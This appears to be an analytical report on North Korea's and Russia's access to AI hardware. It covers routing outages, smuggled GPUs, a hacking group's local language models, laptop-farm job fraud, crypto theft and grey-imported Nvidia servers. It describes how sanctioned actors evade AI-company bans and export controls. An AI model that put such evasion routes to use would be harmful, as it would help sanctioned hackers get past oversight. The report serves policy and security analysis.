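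*Nearly all North Korean websites go offline in mysterious outage* (Reddy, 2026) reports that many North Korean websites failed together around 11 a.m. Korean time on Tuesday 20 October. More than 40 official sites were unreachable or unstable. The monitoring service Telecom Observer later detected nearly six hours of disruption in the country's BGP routing, from 18:10 to 23:50 GMT, according to the Reuters report *North Korean websites hit by intermittent outages, analysts say* (2026). The routing disruption began about 16 hours after the websites started failing.

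Some security experts suspected that North Korea's unstable power supply had caused the failures. Madory, now at the monitoring company Kentik, had better evidence for an attack. Kentik's data showed sharp spikes in traffic from places such as Vietnam, Venezuela and the Philippines, starting when the websites failed. He called it "definitely" a denial-of-service attack in AsiaOne's *North Korean internet was hit by DDoS cyberattack, network monitoring firm says* (2026). The disruption continued on and off for 32 hours. Kentik saw only part of the traffic and could not identify the attackers.

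Whoever caused the outage did not need help from China or Russia. The outage was only intermittent, and many of the sites came back for a time within a day.

### Could Beijing and Moscow disconnect North Korea?

China and Russia together could almost certainly cut off Star's 1,024 addresses. China Unicom would stop accepting the routes that come through Cenbong, and TransTelekom would end its BGP connection with Star. Neither step requires physical work on cables. The Chinese government would also have to make sure that Cenbong did not switch to HKBN, its other provider.

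Each can do less alone. The table assumes that the division of addresses that Madory found in March 2025 still holds.

| Who stops carrying the traffic | What goes offline | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| China Unicom | Blocks routed only through China, and possibly the lookup of all .kp names | Blocks routed through Russia, satellite links |
| TransTelekom | Blocks routed only through Russia | Blocks routed through China, addresses borrowed from Chinese carriers, satellite links |
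| Both | All 1,024 official addresses | Satellite links, and borrowed Chinese addresses unless China blocks those too |

In all three cases the domestic network keeps running.

The .kp entry in the table is based on Aben's 2015 finding that both working servers for North Korea's domain name directory had addresses in the 175.45.176 block. By March 2025, that block was reachable only through China. If the servers are still there and China cut its link, it would be hard to find North Korean websites by name, including those whose own addresses run through Russia, though anyone who knew the latter's numerical addresses could still connect.

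If either China or Russia cut its link, the disruption need not last. Star could announce the lost address blocks through the remaining provider if that provider accepted the routes and had enough capacity. This would take only a small change to a router's settings, but it is uncertain how quickly Star would make it. NK Pro's *North Korea could cut itself off from global internet* describes an outage in which North Korean websites disappeared after the Russian routes were lost, although the Chinese routes stayed up. Either nobody moved the sites' addresses to the Chinese link in time, or the outage had another cause. Ali thought a power shortage was more likely to be the cause.

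Removing routes from the global tables would also isolate North Korea less completely than refusing to carry its traffic. China Unicom could stop announcing North Korea to foreign carriers and still let its own customers in China reach the country. An operator in Pyongyang could then connect to a rented server in China and reach the rest of the internet through it. In Aben's 2015 measurements, some queries were answered while the routes were missing from public records, which is consistent with private paths of this kind. For a thorough cut, China Unicom would have to drop North Korean traffic inside its own network and also block the borrowed addresses, which look like any other Chinese addresses to the rest of the world. Even that would not affect the North Korean operators who work from other countries.

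Neither government is publicly known to have cut North Korea off or threatened to. Routing archives would probably have recorded a cut that lasted hours, because the routes through one country would have disappeared while those through the other remained. The outage that NK Pro described fits this pattern, with the routes through Russia disappearing, but nothing links it to a decision by the Russian government. The archives would not show a threat made in private. The Chinese link survived the American pressure of 2017, and CAIDA still counted two providers in April 2026.

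Neither China nor Russia has an obvious reason to disconnect North Korea. UN sanctions do not forbid them to sell transit, and a carrier that keeps the link open can see which foreign addresses its North Korean customer contacts. It can also block selected destinations or slow the whole connection. If another state asked China for help against an AI system running in Pyongyang, blocking the addresses the system used would be a far smaller request than disconnecting the country. But such a block would be easier to evade, since Star could move the system to another address, or its operators could run it from abroad.

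## AI hardware inside North Korea

The only AI hardware that public evidence firmly links to North Korea is a small number of older Nvidia gaming graphics cards. North Korean researchers have used them for tasks such as face recognition. State agencies have also reportedly ordered far better chips, but the report comes from a single anonymous source. A North Korean hacking group has set up language models on its own machines, though those machines may be outside the country.

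### Gaming cards in research papers

Much of the evidence comes from the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), which the South Korean government funds. Its November 2025 study examined papers that North Korean scientists wrote that year. The papers came from the Mathematical Research Institute of the National Academy of Sciences and from "Pyongyang Lee University", according to Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*. The second name is probably a mistranslation of Pyongyang's university of natural sciences, because the first syllable of *rigwa*, the Korean word for natural science, is also the surname Lee.

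The scientists worked on recognising faces, tracking several moving objects at once, synthesising speech with small models and identifying accents. INSS found that North Korea has developed such lightweight algorithms since the late 1990s for settings with little power and data, according to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025). This work does not need a large computer. A face-recognition model typically has fewer than 100 million weights, compared with 70 billion for the language model in the earlier examples.

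Press accounts call the card in some of these papers a GeForce RTX 2700, which Nvidia does not appear to have sold. Its 2000 series, launched in 2018, included the RTX 2060, 2070 and 2080, so "2700" is probably "2070" with two digits swapped. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news, attributes the name to the South Korean newspaper Chosun Daily. The mistake may have begun in Chosun Daily, the INSS study or a North Korean paper. The RTX 2070 has 8 gigabytes of memory and cost about $500 new.

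Some of the coverage made the finding sound more alarming than it was. It described the card as "banned", but the United States bars exports of nearly all goods to North Korea, including office PCs. INSS warned that the research could help with deepfakes, surveillance and cryptocurrency theft, but did not report that anyone had used the cards to steal anything. MEXC writes that the cards "have been found in North Korean research facilities", which suggests an inspection, but the evidence is what researchers wrote in their own papers.

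Some of the cards may also have belonged to co-authors abroad. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) counts 45 universities and research institutes, several of them in north-eastern China, that have co-authored work with North Korean ones.

In a June 2026 follow-up, INSS found that North Korea relies on older Nvidia cards and Qualcomm chips for military, surveillance and cyber AI, according to an NK News summary in Ground News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities*. The summary contains no model names or quantities. Qualcomm is best known for phone processors, so its chips may be running small trained AI models on phones, cameras or drones, but that is conjecture.

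Daily NK, a Seoul-based news outlet with sources inside North Korea, reported that laboratories at Kim Il Sung University used Nvidia's GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014 with 4 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's 3000 series was current at the time. The same article describes North Korean software that reads licence plates in real time. The software's developers used ordinary processors for the deep learning, apparently because they lacked good graphics cards.

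INSS and Daily NK describe different cards at different institutions, so their reports are probably independent. North Korean researchers' use of older Nvidia gaming cards therefore counts as documented on the scale of evidence set out earlier. The identification of one card as an RTX 2070 is conjecture, and no public source gives a total.

### What a few dozen gaming cards can run

Suppose a laboratory had 36 of these cards and wanted to run an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes shrinks the model from 140 gigabytes to 35 but makes it somewhat less accurate. The laboratory would divide the model among several cards and keep about a quarter of each card's memory free for working data.

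That leaves 6 gigabytes on an RTX 2070, so one copy of the model needs six cards, and 36 cards can hold six copies. To generate each token, the cards read their shares of the weights one after another. An RTX 2070 reads about 448 gigabytes a second, so reading all 35 gigabytes takes at least 0.078 seconds, and a 1,000-token answer takes at least 78 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for the older GTX 980 and for the RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022 that nobody has documented in North Korea.

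| 36 cards of this model | Memory per card | Copies of the 70-billion-weight model | Shortest time for a 1,000-token answer | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 980 | 4 GB | 3 | 156 seconds | 0.2 |
| RTX 2070 | 8 GB | 6 | 78 seconds | 1.1 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 18 | 35 seconds | 6 |

The last column uses 16-bit speeds in the more precise of the two modes that Nvidia lists for the newer cards. The GTX 980 has no fast 16-bit mode, so its figure uses its 32-bit speed. In practice, answers would take longer than the table shows because passing data between cards adds delays.

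Even the RTX 2070s would be useful to a small team of hackers or analysts, since each copy of the model can answer several people's questions at once. The 36 cards would draw about 6 kilowatts, or perhaps 10 with the computers around them. In practice, neither they nor the RTX 4090s could train the 70-billion-weight model, because training a model of that size normally takes over a terabyte of memory. Even with enough memory, at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, the RTX 2070s would need more than 400 years and the RTX 4090s more than 80. The cards could still train face and speech models like those that INSS describes, and fine-tune a small language model.

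### Reports of smuggled high-end GPUs

State agencies may have much better hardware than the universities. In Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China for hacking* (2026), a source in China says North Korean trading companies have been shipping in computers and parts since the beginning of January. Some computers went to individuals, but a substantial portion were high-performance machines for state organisations, which also ordered "top-of-the-line GPUs". The source said the buyers were generally powerful agencies in charge of hacking teams or military research. Chinese customs will not clear sanctioned goods, so the traders smuggle them across the border from Liaoning and Jilin provinces.

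Daily NK adds that cutting-edge GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that the price reportedly does not deter some agencies. Gaming cards cost far less, so the price suggests data center accelerators such as the H100. But the article gives no models or quantities, and a trader might also call the best gaming card "top of the line".

The report that agencies ordered such GPUs is weakly supported, because readers cannot tell who the source is or how the source knows. The GPUs' intended use is conjecture, and Daily NK describes it with the word "presumably". No public evidence confirms that any data center accelerator has reached North Korea.

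The story is still plausible. A hundred H100s at roughly $30,000 each would cost $3 million, which is little compared with North Korea's income from stolen cryptocurrency. Trade across the Chinese border is also growing. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, June 16, 2026* (2026) reports that it reached $325.8 million in April 2026, the highest monthly figure in eight years. A few crates of chips would be easy to miss in that traffic, and smuggled chips would not appear in the trade figures.

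### Kimsuky's local language models

The South Korean security firm Genians has found evidence that North Korean hackers run AI models on machines they control. It spent months analysing logs from servers used by Kimsuky, a hacking group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. The group used these servers to develop and control its malware and to experiment with AI. Genians announced the findings on 10 August 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Genian Analyzes North Korea's Kimsuky AI Attack Activities*.

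The logs contained traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running language models locally. Ollama creates a pair of key files when it first starts, and both were present, so somebody had launched the program. In the GPT4All folder, Genians found a database that the program creates when a user connects it to a collection of documents. The model can then search them for material relevant to a question. Genians warns that hackers could use this feature to find valuable information in large volumes of stolen files.

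The group had also collected Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech-recognition model, and software packages for adding language models to its own programs. The packages included add-ons that speed up a model on Nvidia GPUs. The group had saved copies of Korean blog tutorials on machine learning as well. Genians found no large training datasets or fine-tuned models, and concluded that the group was learning to build existing AI into its attacks.

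These traces reveal little about hardware. All three programs can run a small model on an ordinary PC without a GPU. The Nvidia add-ons suggest that the group had a suitable card or hoped to get one, but Genians does not identify any card or say which models the group ran.

The location of the machines is also uncertain. One log listed the computer's manufacturer as "Arirang", a North Korean brand of tablets and phones. Genians does not consider this enough to establish who made the computer or where it was operating. It has stronger evidence that the operators were North Korean, because they also repeatedly typed North Korean spellings and used methods that match earlier Kimsuky attacks. Genians is the only source for the logs, so this report treats the installation of the programs as reported, not confirmed.

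The operators also asked ChatGPT questions, but OpenAI can read what they type there and close their accounts. With an open-weight model on their own machine, no outside company can read their prompts or cut off their access, and the model keeps working without an internet connection.

### Electricity and data centers

In *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략*, a study of North Korea's cyber and AI strategy, Yoon (윤, 2025) lists energy, weak hardware and the lack of data on a closed network among the country's main constraints. The energy shortage matters mostly for large sites. By South Korean estimates, the North generates roughly 25 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 2.9 gigawatts. A thousand H100s would use less than 0.05 percent of that, but a hundred thousand would use almost 5 percent, which would be hard to spare in a country already short of power.

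Unreliable electricity is a problem for a site of any size, because each power cut would stop a training run and send it back to its last saved point. A small site could keep running through cuts with batteries and a diesel generator, and a portable generator could power the 36 gaming cards.

No public source identifies an AI data center in North Korea. Ordinary server rooms must exist, because the domestic intranet carries online shopping, payments and university courses. Yoon also describes a national science and technology network, with a hub in Pyongyang, that factories and farms had to join in 2018. Cloud services were a popular theme at a state technology exhibition in 2021. All this requires servers and storage, but not necessarily accelerators.

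If a state agency has gathered better chips in one place, that place could be Research Center 227, a new AI unit of the Reconnaissance General Bureau. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) cites reporting that the bureau is setting up such units near universities that train hackers and AI specialists, such as Kim Chaek University of Technology. The paper does not list the units' equipment.

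The state budget does not help in estimating North Korea's AI hardware, because the government publishes only growth rates and the science budget also covers space research. Planned spending on science and technology rose by 9.5 percent in 2024 and 9.0 percent in 2025, according to Yoon, while the whole budget grew by less than 4 percent each year.

### Russian and Chinese help since 2024

Russia and North Korea signed an agreement on 19 June 2024 that commits them to cooperate in science and technology, including AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. Yoon thinks the agreement could partly make up for the limits of developing technology in isolation. INSS also thinks closer ties with Russia and China could speed up North Korea's practical use of AI. No public evidence shows that Russia has supplied accelerators. Russia has to get around export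 controls to obtain its own, so it could more easily share expertise or let North Koreans use its machines remotely than send them hardware.

China's known contribution is academic. 38 North found that Northeastern University and the Harbin Institute of Technology were among the universities particularly active in potential AI research with North Koreans. Their main partners were Kim Il Sung University, the National Academy of Science and Kim Chaek University of Technology. These links provide knowledge and perhaps some computing time. Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited North Korea in June 2026 and agreed to more cooperation across sectors, according to the Institute for the Study of War, but that general promise is not evidence of chip deliveries.

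### No public evidence of a large cluster

No public evidence shows a large AI cluster in North Korea. An undisguised site of 100 megawatts or more would probably have been found, because foreign analysts have searched satellite images of the country for missile and nuclear facilities for decades. But an analyst looking for missiles might not recognise a 10-megawatt site, and North Korea has long experience of building military facilities underground.

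Satellite images would probably miss a cluster of a thousand H100-equivalents or fewer, so the lack of evidence for one proves very little. The research papers are weak evidence of scarcity, because North Korea's leading scientists would probably not be relying on old gaming cards if the country had hundreds of modern accelerators for general use. But Daily NK's source named hacking and military agencies as the buyers of the best GPUs, and those agencies don't publish papers about their equipment. The public evidence is therefore about as consistent with a military cluster of several hundred smuggled accelerators as with no cluster.

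## North Korean remote workers and computers outside the country

North Korea also uses computers in other countries. Its information technology (IT) workers take remote jobs with foreign companies under false names, and its hackers rent servers and open accounts with AI companies. Both groups earn money that could buy accelerators, and both have years of practice using foreign machines while hiding their identities.

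### How the job scheme works

American prosecutors describe much the same arrangement in each case. A North Korean, often living in China or Russia, uses a stolen or borrowed identity to apply for a remote job at an American company. The company, believing it has hired an American, sends a work laptop to an address in the United States. A paid helper there keeps the laptop running, and the worker controls it from abroad. Because the laptop is in the United States, its internet address gives the employer no reason for suspicion. Prosecutors call a home that holds several of these laptops a *laptop farm*.

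*The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), describes North Koreans in Laos who worked through computers that helpers kept in Ukraine.

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 American companies, including a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and a top-five television network. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million for Chapman and North Korea. Agents seized more than 90 laptops from her home in October 2023. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025, and a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison that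 July.

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of about 200 computers. The 29 searches appear to include 21 from that month and eight from October 2024. The department also charged a group that had placed workers at more than 100 companies and earned over $5 million. One member abroad used a company laptop to access export-controlled technical data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Kejia Wang, one of the group's American organisers, later received a 108-month sentence, according to the department.

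In a larger sweep between 21 and 25 September 2026, the FBI raided more than 40 homes in Texas, and it seized 187 laptops and other devices over the whole operation, according to Greig (2026) in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*. The Justice Department's announcement of 13 October also covered an indictment in Ohio over a scheme that affected more than 70 employers and earned about $3 million. The department did not respond when Greig asked whether the Ohio case and the Texas raids were connected.

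Researchers expected the disruption from the raids to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. The workers can replace both their helpers and the identities they use. According to the Justice Department, a Ukrainian named Oleksandr Didenko managed up to 871 identities through a website that sold and rented them to IT workers, and he helped run at least three laptop farms in the United States.

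The laptops have almost no value for AI computing. The three sets of seizures total roughly 480 devices. If each could perform 2 trillion operations a second, a plausible figure for an office laptop, all 480 would equal about one H100. But a laptop may give a worker access to the employer's network, and some employers rent accelerators from cloud companies. A worker with the right permissions could start a computing job on those accelerators. None of these cases includes an allegation that a worker did this.

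### How many workers there are and what they earn

The MSMT estimates that North Korea had between 1,000 and 2,000 IT workers abroad in early 2025. China hosted 1,000 to 1,500 of them and Russia 150 to 300, with small groups in Laos, Cambodia and four African countries. Another 450 to 1,200 worked from North Korea itself. The team calls these figures conservative. In 2023 the UN Panel of Experts estimated that 3,000 to 10,000 were abroad. Some of the difference may be real, because many workers went home during and after the pandemic, but both ranges are wide because outsiders know little about the actual numbers.

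The MSMT expected Russia to take in 350 to 1,800 more IT workers during 2025, many of them on student visas. North Korea is also expanding its capacity to base workers at home, in Pyongyang, Sinuiju and Rason. China Unicom, TransTelekom and Cenbong, the companies on North Korea's two internet routes, have all worked to improve the country's connection. Workers at home depend on those routes, so cutting the routes would stop their work, while their colleagues in China could continue.

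According to the MSMT, the workers probably earned between $350 million and $800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. The team attributes this range to information from a member government and does not explain the calculation. As a rough check, the 1,450 to 3,200 workers the team counted, at the average of $10,000 a month it cites, would earn between $174 million and $384 million a year, which barely reaches the bottom of the published range. Either there are more workers than the team counted, or they earn more than the average it used.

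These are gross earnings, and the North Korean state does not receive all of them. In the case involving Kejia Wang, the American helpers took at least $696,000 of the $5 million. The workers may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent. Much of the rest goes to the organisations that sent them, including the defence ministry and the department in charge of munitions.

### Stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea makes more money from theft than from remote jobs. The MSMT counts at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. A group known as TraderTraitor took about $1.46 billion of the 2025 amount from the exchange Bybit in a single theft in February. The US State Department later added $400 million for the last months of the year, bringing the 2025 total above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on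 DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

The theft figures are better supported than the wage figures. Cryptocurrency transactions leave a public record, so investigators can see how much left a victim's account and trace where it went. The MSMT worked with the companies Chainalysis and Mandiant and published a list of 40 thefts with dates, victims and amounts. Identifying the thief takes more judgement than measuring the loss. The team left out thefts it could not attribute to North Korea with high certainty, so the true total may be higher. IT workers committed nine of the 31 thefts listed for 2024, but those nine totalled only about $23 million.

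The list gives the value of the coins at the time of each theft, but thieves lose part of that value when they turn the coins into money they can spend. Exchange rates move, brokers take a cut, and a company that issues or holds a coin can sometimes freeze it. In March 2024 a developer who was probably a North Korean IT worker took $62.5 million from an online game called Munchables. The thieves could move the coins only in tiny amounts or after a 14-day wait, and they returned them the next day. By contrast, the MSMT believes that TraderTraitor had cashed out all of the Bybit money by September 2025, seven months after the theft.

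### What the money could buy

The table converts these sums into computing power. The assumed price of an H100 is $30,000, as in the earlier estimate for smuggled chips, and the assumed rent is $3 an hour, or about $26,000 a year. Both are round figures, market prices change quickly, and a smuggler would charge extra.

| Source of money | Amount | H100s it could buy | H100s it could rent for a year |
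|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman scheme, whole period | $17 million | 570 | 650 |
| IT workers in 2024, low estimate | $350 million | 12,000 | 13,000 |
| IT workers in 2024, high estimate | $800 million | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Cryptocurrency stolen in 2024 | $1.19 billion | 40,000 | 45,000 |
| Cryptocurrency stolen, January to September 2025 | $1.65 billion | 55,000 | 63,000 |
| Bybit theft alone, February 2025 | $1.46 billion | 49,000 | 56,000 |

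The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes about 500 H100-years to train. At $3 per H100-hour, that would cost about $13 million, less than the Chapman scheme earned. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $210 million, less than the low estimate of what IT workers earn in a year.

North Korea has other uses for the money, especially its weapons programmes. The MSMT estimates that cryptocurrency theft supplied about a third of the country's foreign currency in 2024. Still, a lack of money is clearly not what prevents the country from having a large cluster. Forty thousand H100s would fill 5,000 servers, weigh more than 500 tonnes with those servers, and draw about 52 megawatts. Someone would have to smuggle all of that over the border and then find the electricity. Renting computers abroad avoids both problems, but the customer has to find a company willing to provide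 them.

### Accounts with AI companies

North Koreans already use some of the world's largest AI data centers as ordinary chatbot customers. The MSMT reports that two theft groups, TraderTraitor and CryptoCore, have obtained ChatGPT accounts. It cites OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), which describes North Korean users asking for help debugging code, looking up intrusion tools and researching cryptocurrency. Others have used ChatGPT to invent identities for job applications.

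Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes North Korean IT workers who used Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the job. Many of them apparently could not write basic code or correspond professionally in English without it. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) reports that North Korean hackers asked Gemini about free hosting providers, among other things. North Korean hackers were still using chatbots in 2026, when Kimsuky put questions to ChatGPT.

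OpenAI and Anthropic banned the accounts they identified. A ban takes effect immediately because the model runs on the company's servers and the customer never has the weights. Finding the accounts is harder, and OpenAI found some of its North Korean users only after a tip from another company. A banned user with a supply of borrowed identities can also open a new account the same day.

Banning an account also achieves little if the user can get the same model elsewhere. TraderTraitor acquired accounts with the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so a group that lost its accounts could download a model and run it on rented or smuggled hardware.

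Such an account lets North Korea use a far stronger model than a few dozen gaming cards could run. But North Korea would have to rent accelerators to host a model of its choice.

### Renting servers abroad

North Korean hackers rent ordinary servers. One group, Andariel, uses ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) partly to cover its costs, including virtual server rental. The MSMT also found that North Koreans had used servers in the Netherlands for attacks and money laundering. Russian middlemen often choose European hosting companies because they are easy to sign up with. Dutch authorities have shut down some of the criminal services involved.

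No public case shows North Korea obtaining large-scale AI computing abroad, whether by renting it, through an employer's account or with stolen passwords. This lack of cases is weaker evidence against small-scale use. Running one copy of the 70-billion-weight model takes two H100s, which would cost about $53,000 a year to rent, less than half the average IT worker's wage. A rental this small, under a borrowed name, would look like any start-up's, and if a provider did notice and close the account, the public would probably never hear of it. Prosecutors might not mention it either, because the usual charges are fraud, identity theft and money laundering.

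A thousand linked H100s would be much harder to rent unnoticed. They would cost $72,000 a day for six months, and a provider would normally negotiate a contract of that size and want to know who was paying. An employer would soon notice the same charge on its own cloud account. A front company with a plausible business could still pass the checks, as the sham property company in the Florida case did. North Korea could have rented a training cluster, but the lack of any known case is modest evidence that it hasn't.

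A government trying to stop a dangerous AI system can reach a machine rented outside North Korea more easily than one in Pyongyang. The provider can switch the machine off within minutes, so no one has to cut a cable or bomb a building. In a cooperating country, a court can also order the provider to preserve the disks and hand over payment records. Copies of the weights stored elsewhere would survive the shutdown.

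The authorities also have to find the machine first. According to the Ohio indictment, that scheme ran from 2019 until about July 2025. A cluster of accelerators attracts more attention than laptops in spare rooms, but a model could do a lot of damage in far less time than that.

Whether a rented server stays online also depends on the provider's government. In 2024 a member of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) gave China details of four groups of North Korean IT workers on its territory. China gave no sign of acting on the information, although it did send home other North Korean workers that year. The MSMT gave 35 countries advance notice of its September 2026 report on overseas labour and a chance to respond. A North Korean who wanted a server to stay online would have good reason to rent it in China or from one of the Russian hosts that ignore complaints.

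## Russia's AI clusters and the supply of chips to them

Russia has much more known AI hardware than North Korea, partly because Russian companies used to advertise theirs. Seven machines that started up between 2019 and 2023 have the combined computing power of about 1,800 H100s. The owners have disclosed little since then, but trade records indicate that about 8,000 H100s entered the country from India over five months in 2024. Nobody has publicly traced where those chips ended up.

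### The published clusters

The internet company Yandex owns three of the seven machines, all with A100s. The largest, Chervonenkis, has 1,592 chips in 199 servers, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*. The other two, Galushkin and Lyapunov, have 1,088 and 1,096 chips, according to *Galushkin* (2021) and *Lyapunov* (2021) on ICT.Moscow, a technology site that Moscow's city government supports. The state-controlled bank Sberbank (Sber) launched Christofari Neo in 2021 with more than 700 A100s, according to Data Center Dynamics.

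In *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs*, Shilov mistakes Chervonenkis's 1,592 chips for 1,592 nodes. At eight chips per node, that many nodes would hold about 12,700 A100s. Chervonenkis draws only 583 kilowatts, which is too little for a machine of that size. It works out to 366 watts for each of 1,592 chips, and a single A100 can draw 400. The machine's speed also fits 1,592 chips. It scored 21.5 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) on the TOP500 test, or 13.5 trillion operations a second per chip, compared with 14.7 trillion for Galushkin.

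The chip counts of two other machines have to be calculated:

- GROM belongs to the mobile operator MTS. TOP500 lists it with 19,840 cores in Nvidia's DGX A100 servers, a model that holds eight A100s, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Sophia*. Each server counts as 992 cores (128 in its processors and 108 in each A100), so GROM has 20 servers and 160 chips.
- Sber's first Christofari, from 2019, uses the older V100 and scored 6.7 petaflops, according to East-West Digital News' *Sberbank and SberCloud launch Russia’s fastest supercomputer*. Summit, with its 27,648 V100s, scored about 149. At the same speed per chip, Christofari has roughly 1,200.

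Moscow State University (MSU) opened the seventh machine, MSU-270, in September 2023 without naming its chips. In *Суперкомпьютеры и параллельная обработка данных*, a lecture for MSU students, Antonov (2024) lists 80 nodes, each with 128 processor cores, 2,048 gigabytes of memory, 5 "AI petaflops" and a power draw of 6.5 kilowatts. Nvidia published the same four figures for a version of its eight-chip A100 server, so MSU-270 probably has 640 A100s. Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* put the total at around 100 accelerators, but most nodes would then have only one, and no accelerator on sale at the time reached 5 petaflops.

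| Cluster | Owner | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents | Basis for the chip count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 2021 | 1,592 A100s | 500 | Yandex |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 2021 | 1,096 A100s | 350 | ICT.Moscow |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 2021 | 1,088 A100s | 340 | ICT.Moscow |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | 2021 | At least 700 A100s | 220 | Data Center Dynamics |
| MSU-270 | MSU | 2023 | About 640 A100s | 200 | Calculated from Antonov |
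| Christofari | Sber | 2019 | About 1,200 V100s | 150 | Calculated from East-West Digital News |
| GROM | MTS | 2021 | About 160 A100s | 50 | Calculated from TOP500 |
| Total | | | | About 1,800 | |

In March 2025, xAI's Colossus, in the United States, had about 110 times the computing power of Russia's seven clusters combined. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest of 2026, has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. If about a gigawatt of that powers computing equipment of Nvidia's B200 generation, the site would have the computing power of roughly 1.1 million H100s, or 600 times the Russian total.

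### What the list leaves out

The list is probably missing at least one military cluster. Large Russian defence organisations founded the technology center Modul in the 1990s, and in 2021 it had the country's second most powerful group of Nvidia DGX servers. The ranking comes from an older press report cited in *“Sunny Peak” of Sparrow Hills* (2024), an investigation by T-invariant, an independent outlet that covers Russian science. The report gives no chip count.

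The listed machines may also have grown. Several people in the industry told T-invariant they believed Yandex, Sber and MTS had been upgrading theirs with smuggled or unofficially imported parts. They thought this was why MSU stopped updating its ranking of Russia's 50 fastest computers after the invasion of Ukraine. The ranking has since returned, but MSU did not submit MSU-270 to the TOP500. On the other hand, some of the older chips will have failed by now, and the total does not account for drone damage in 2026.

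HSE University in Moscow discloses more about its hardware than most owners do, and lists H100s and H200s among the chips in its 51-node cluster. Nvidia only began shipping the H200 in 2024, so the H200s must have reached Russia after the export ban. The cluster adds little to Russia's total computing power, but it is good evidence that recent accelerators still reach the country.

### Nvidia parts under an invented brand

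*Grey imports* are goods that enter a country without the maker's consent, usually through a third country. Russia legalised them for listed brands in 2022 under the name "parallel import". The best-described case involving AI hardware is MSU-270.

Argo Technology East, a Russian company, was the only bidder in both of MSU's tenders for the machine. The contracts came to about 2.8 billion roubles, or $25 to $28 million. Every component in the tender documents carried the brand name SOLAR PEAK, which does not exist on the world market. T-invariant found the brand in Argo's product safety declarations, which named the supplier as Greatzc Technology, a Hong Kong company that also sells through the shopping site AliExpress. The technical details of the cables, nodes and modules matched Nvidia products, and those of the switches matched Huawei products. A former MSU employee identified the black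 boxes in the official photographs as Supermicro servers with Nvidia cards.

Moscow State University (MSU) announced that the machine actively used domestic nodes and components. There is strong evidence that its accelerators are not domestic, because the tender documents, the employee's account and the figures in Antonov's lecture all indicate Nvidia chips. The exact model and number of chips are conjecture. If there are 640, MSU paid about $40,000 to $44,000 per chip, including the servers, network and storage.

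The university's rector, Viktor Sadovnichy, said that MSU-270 might be the second or third most powerful computer in the world. He was probably comparing its 400 "AI petaflops" with scores on the TOP500 list, where 400 petaflops would have ranked third in June 2023. But the TOP500 counts 64-bit operations, while MSU's figure counts 16-bit operations at Nvidia's doubled advertised speed. If each of its chips ran as fast on the TOP500 test as those in Chervonenkis, MSU-270 would score about 9 petaflops.

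Buying through middlemen also reduces performance. An engineer familiar with Nvidia's rules told T-invariant that a buyer without Nvidia's support loses 20 to 30 percent of performance but still gets a working machine. A Chinese company could avoid the loss by assembling a test cluster, getting help from Nvidia as a legitimate customer, and then reselling the equipment.

### A drug company's server exports

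The Indian shipments were far larger. Shreya Life Sciences exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024, according to customs data reported for Bloomberg by Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) in *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*. Each server, a PowerEdge XE9680, holds eight accelerators. The 998 servers with available specifications had H100s, so they alone contained 7,984 of these chips, with more than four times the computing power of the seven published clusters.

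The shipments were worth $300 million, or about $270,000 per server, which is a plausible price for eight H100s. At least 834 of the servers came from Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to Russia* reports that Shreya was founded in Moscow in 1995 and exported only $22 million of medicines between January 2022 and August 2024. Shreya's main Russian customer, Main Chain, was about 18 months old, and its director had previously run small tourism companies.

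The United States put Shreya on its sanctions list on 30 October 2024, three days after Bloomberg's article. OFAC (2024) confirmed that Shreya had sent AI servers to Russia but valued its shipments of American-branded technology since 2023 at only tens of millions of dollars. It did not explain the difference from Bloomberg's figure. Even $50 million would buy about 185 servers at Bloomberg's average price, with nearly 1,500 H100s. Bloomberg's analysis is the only source for the larger quantity.

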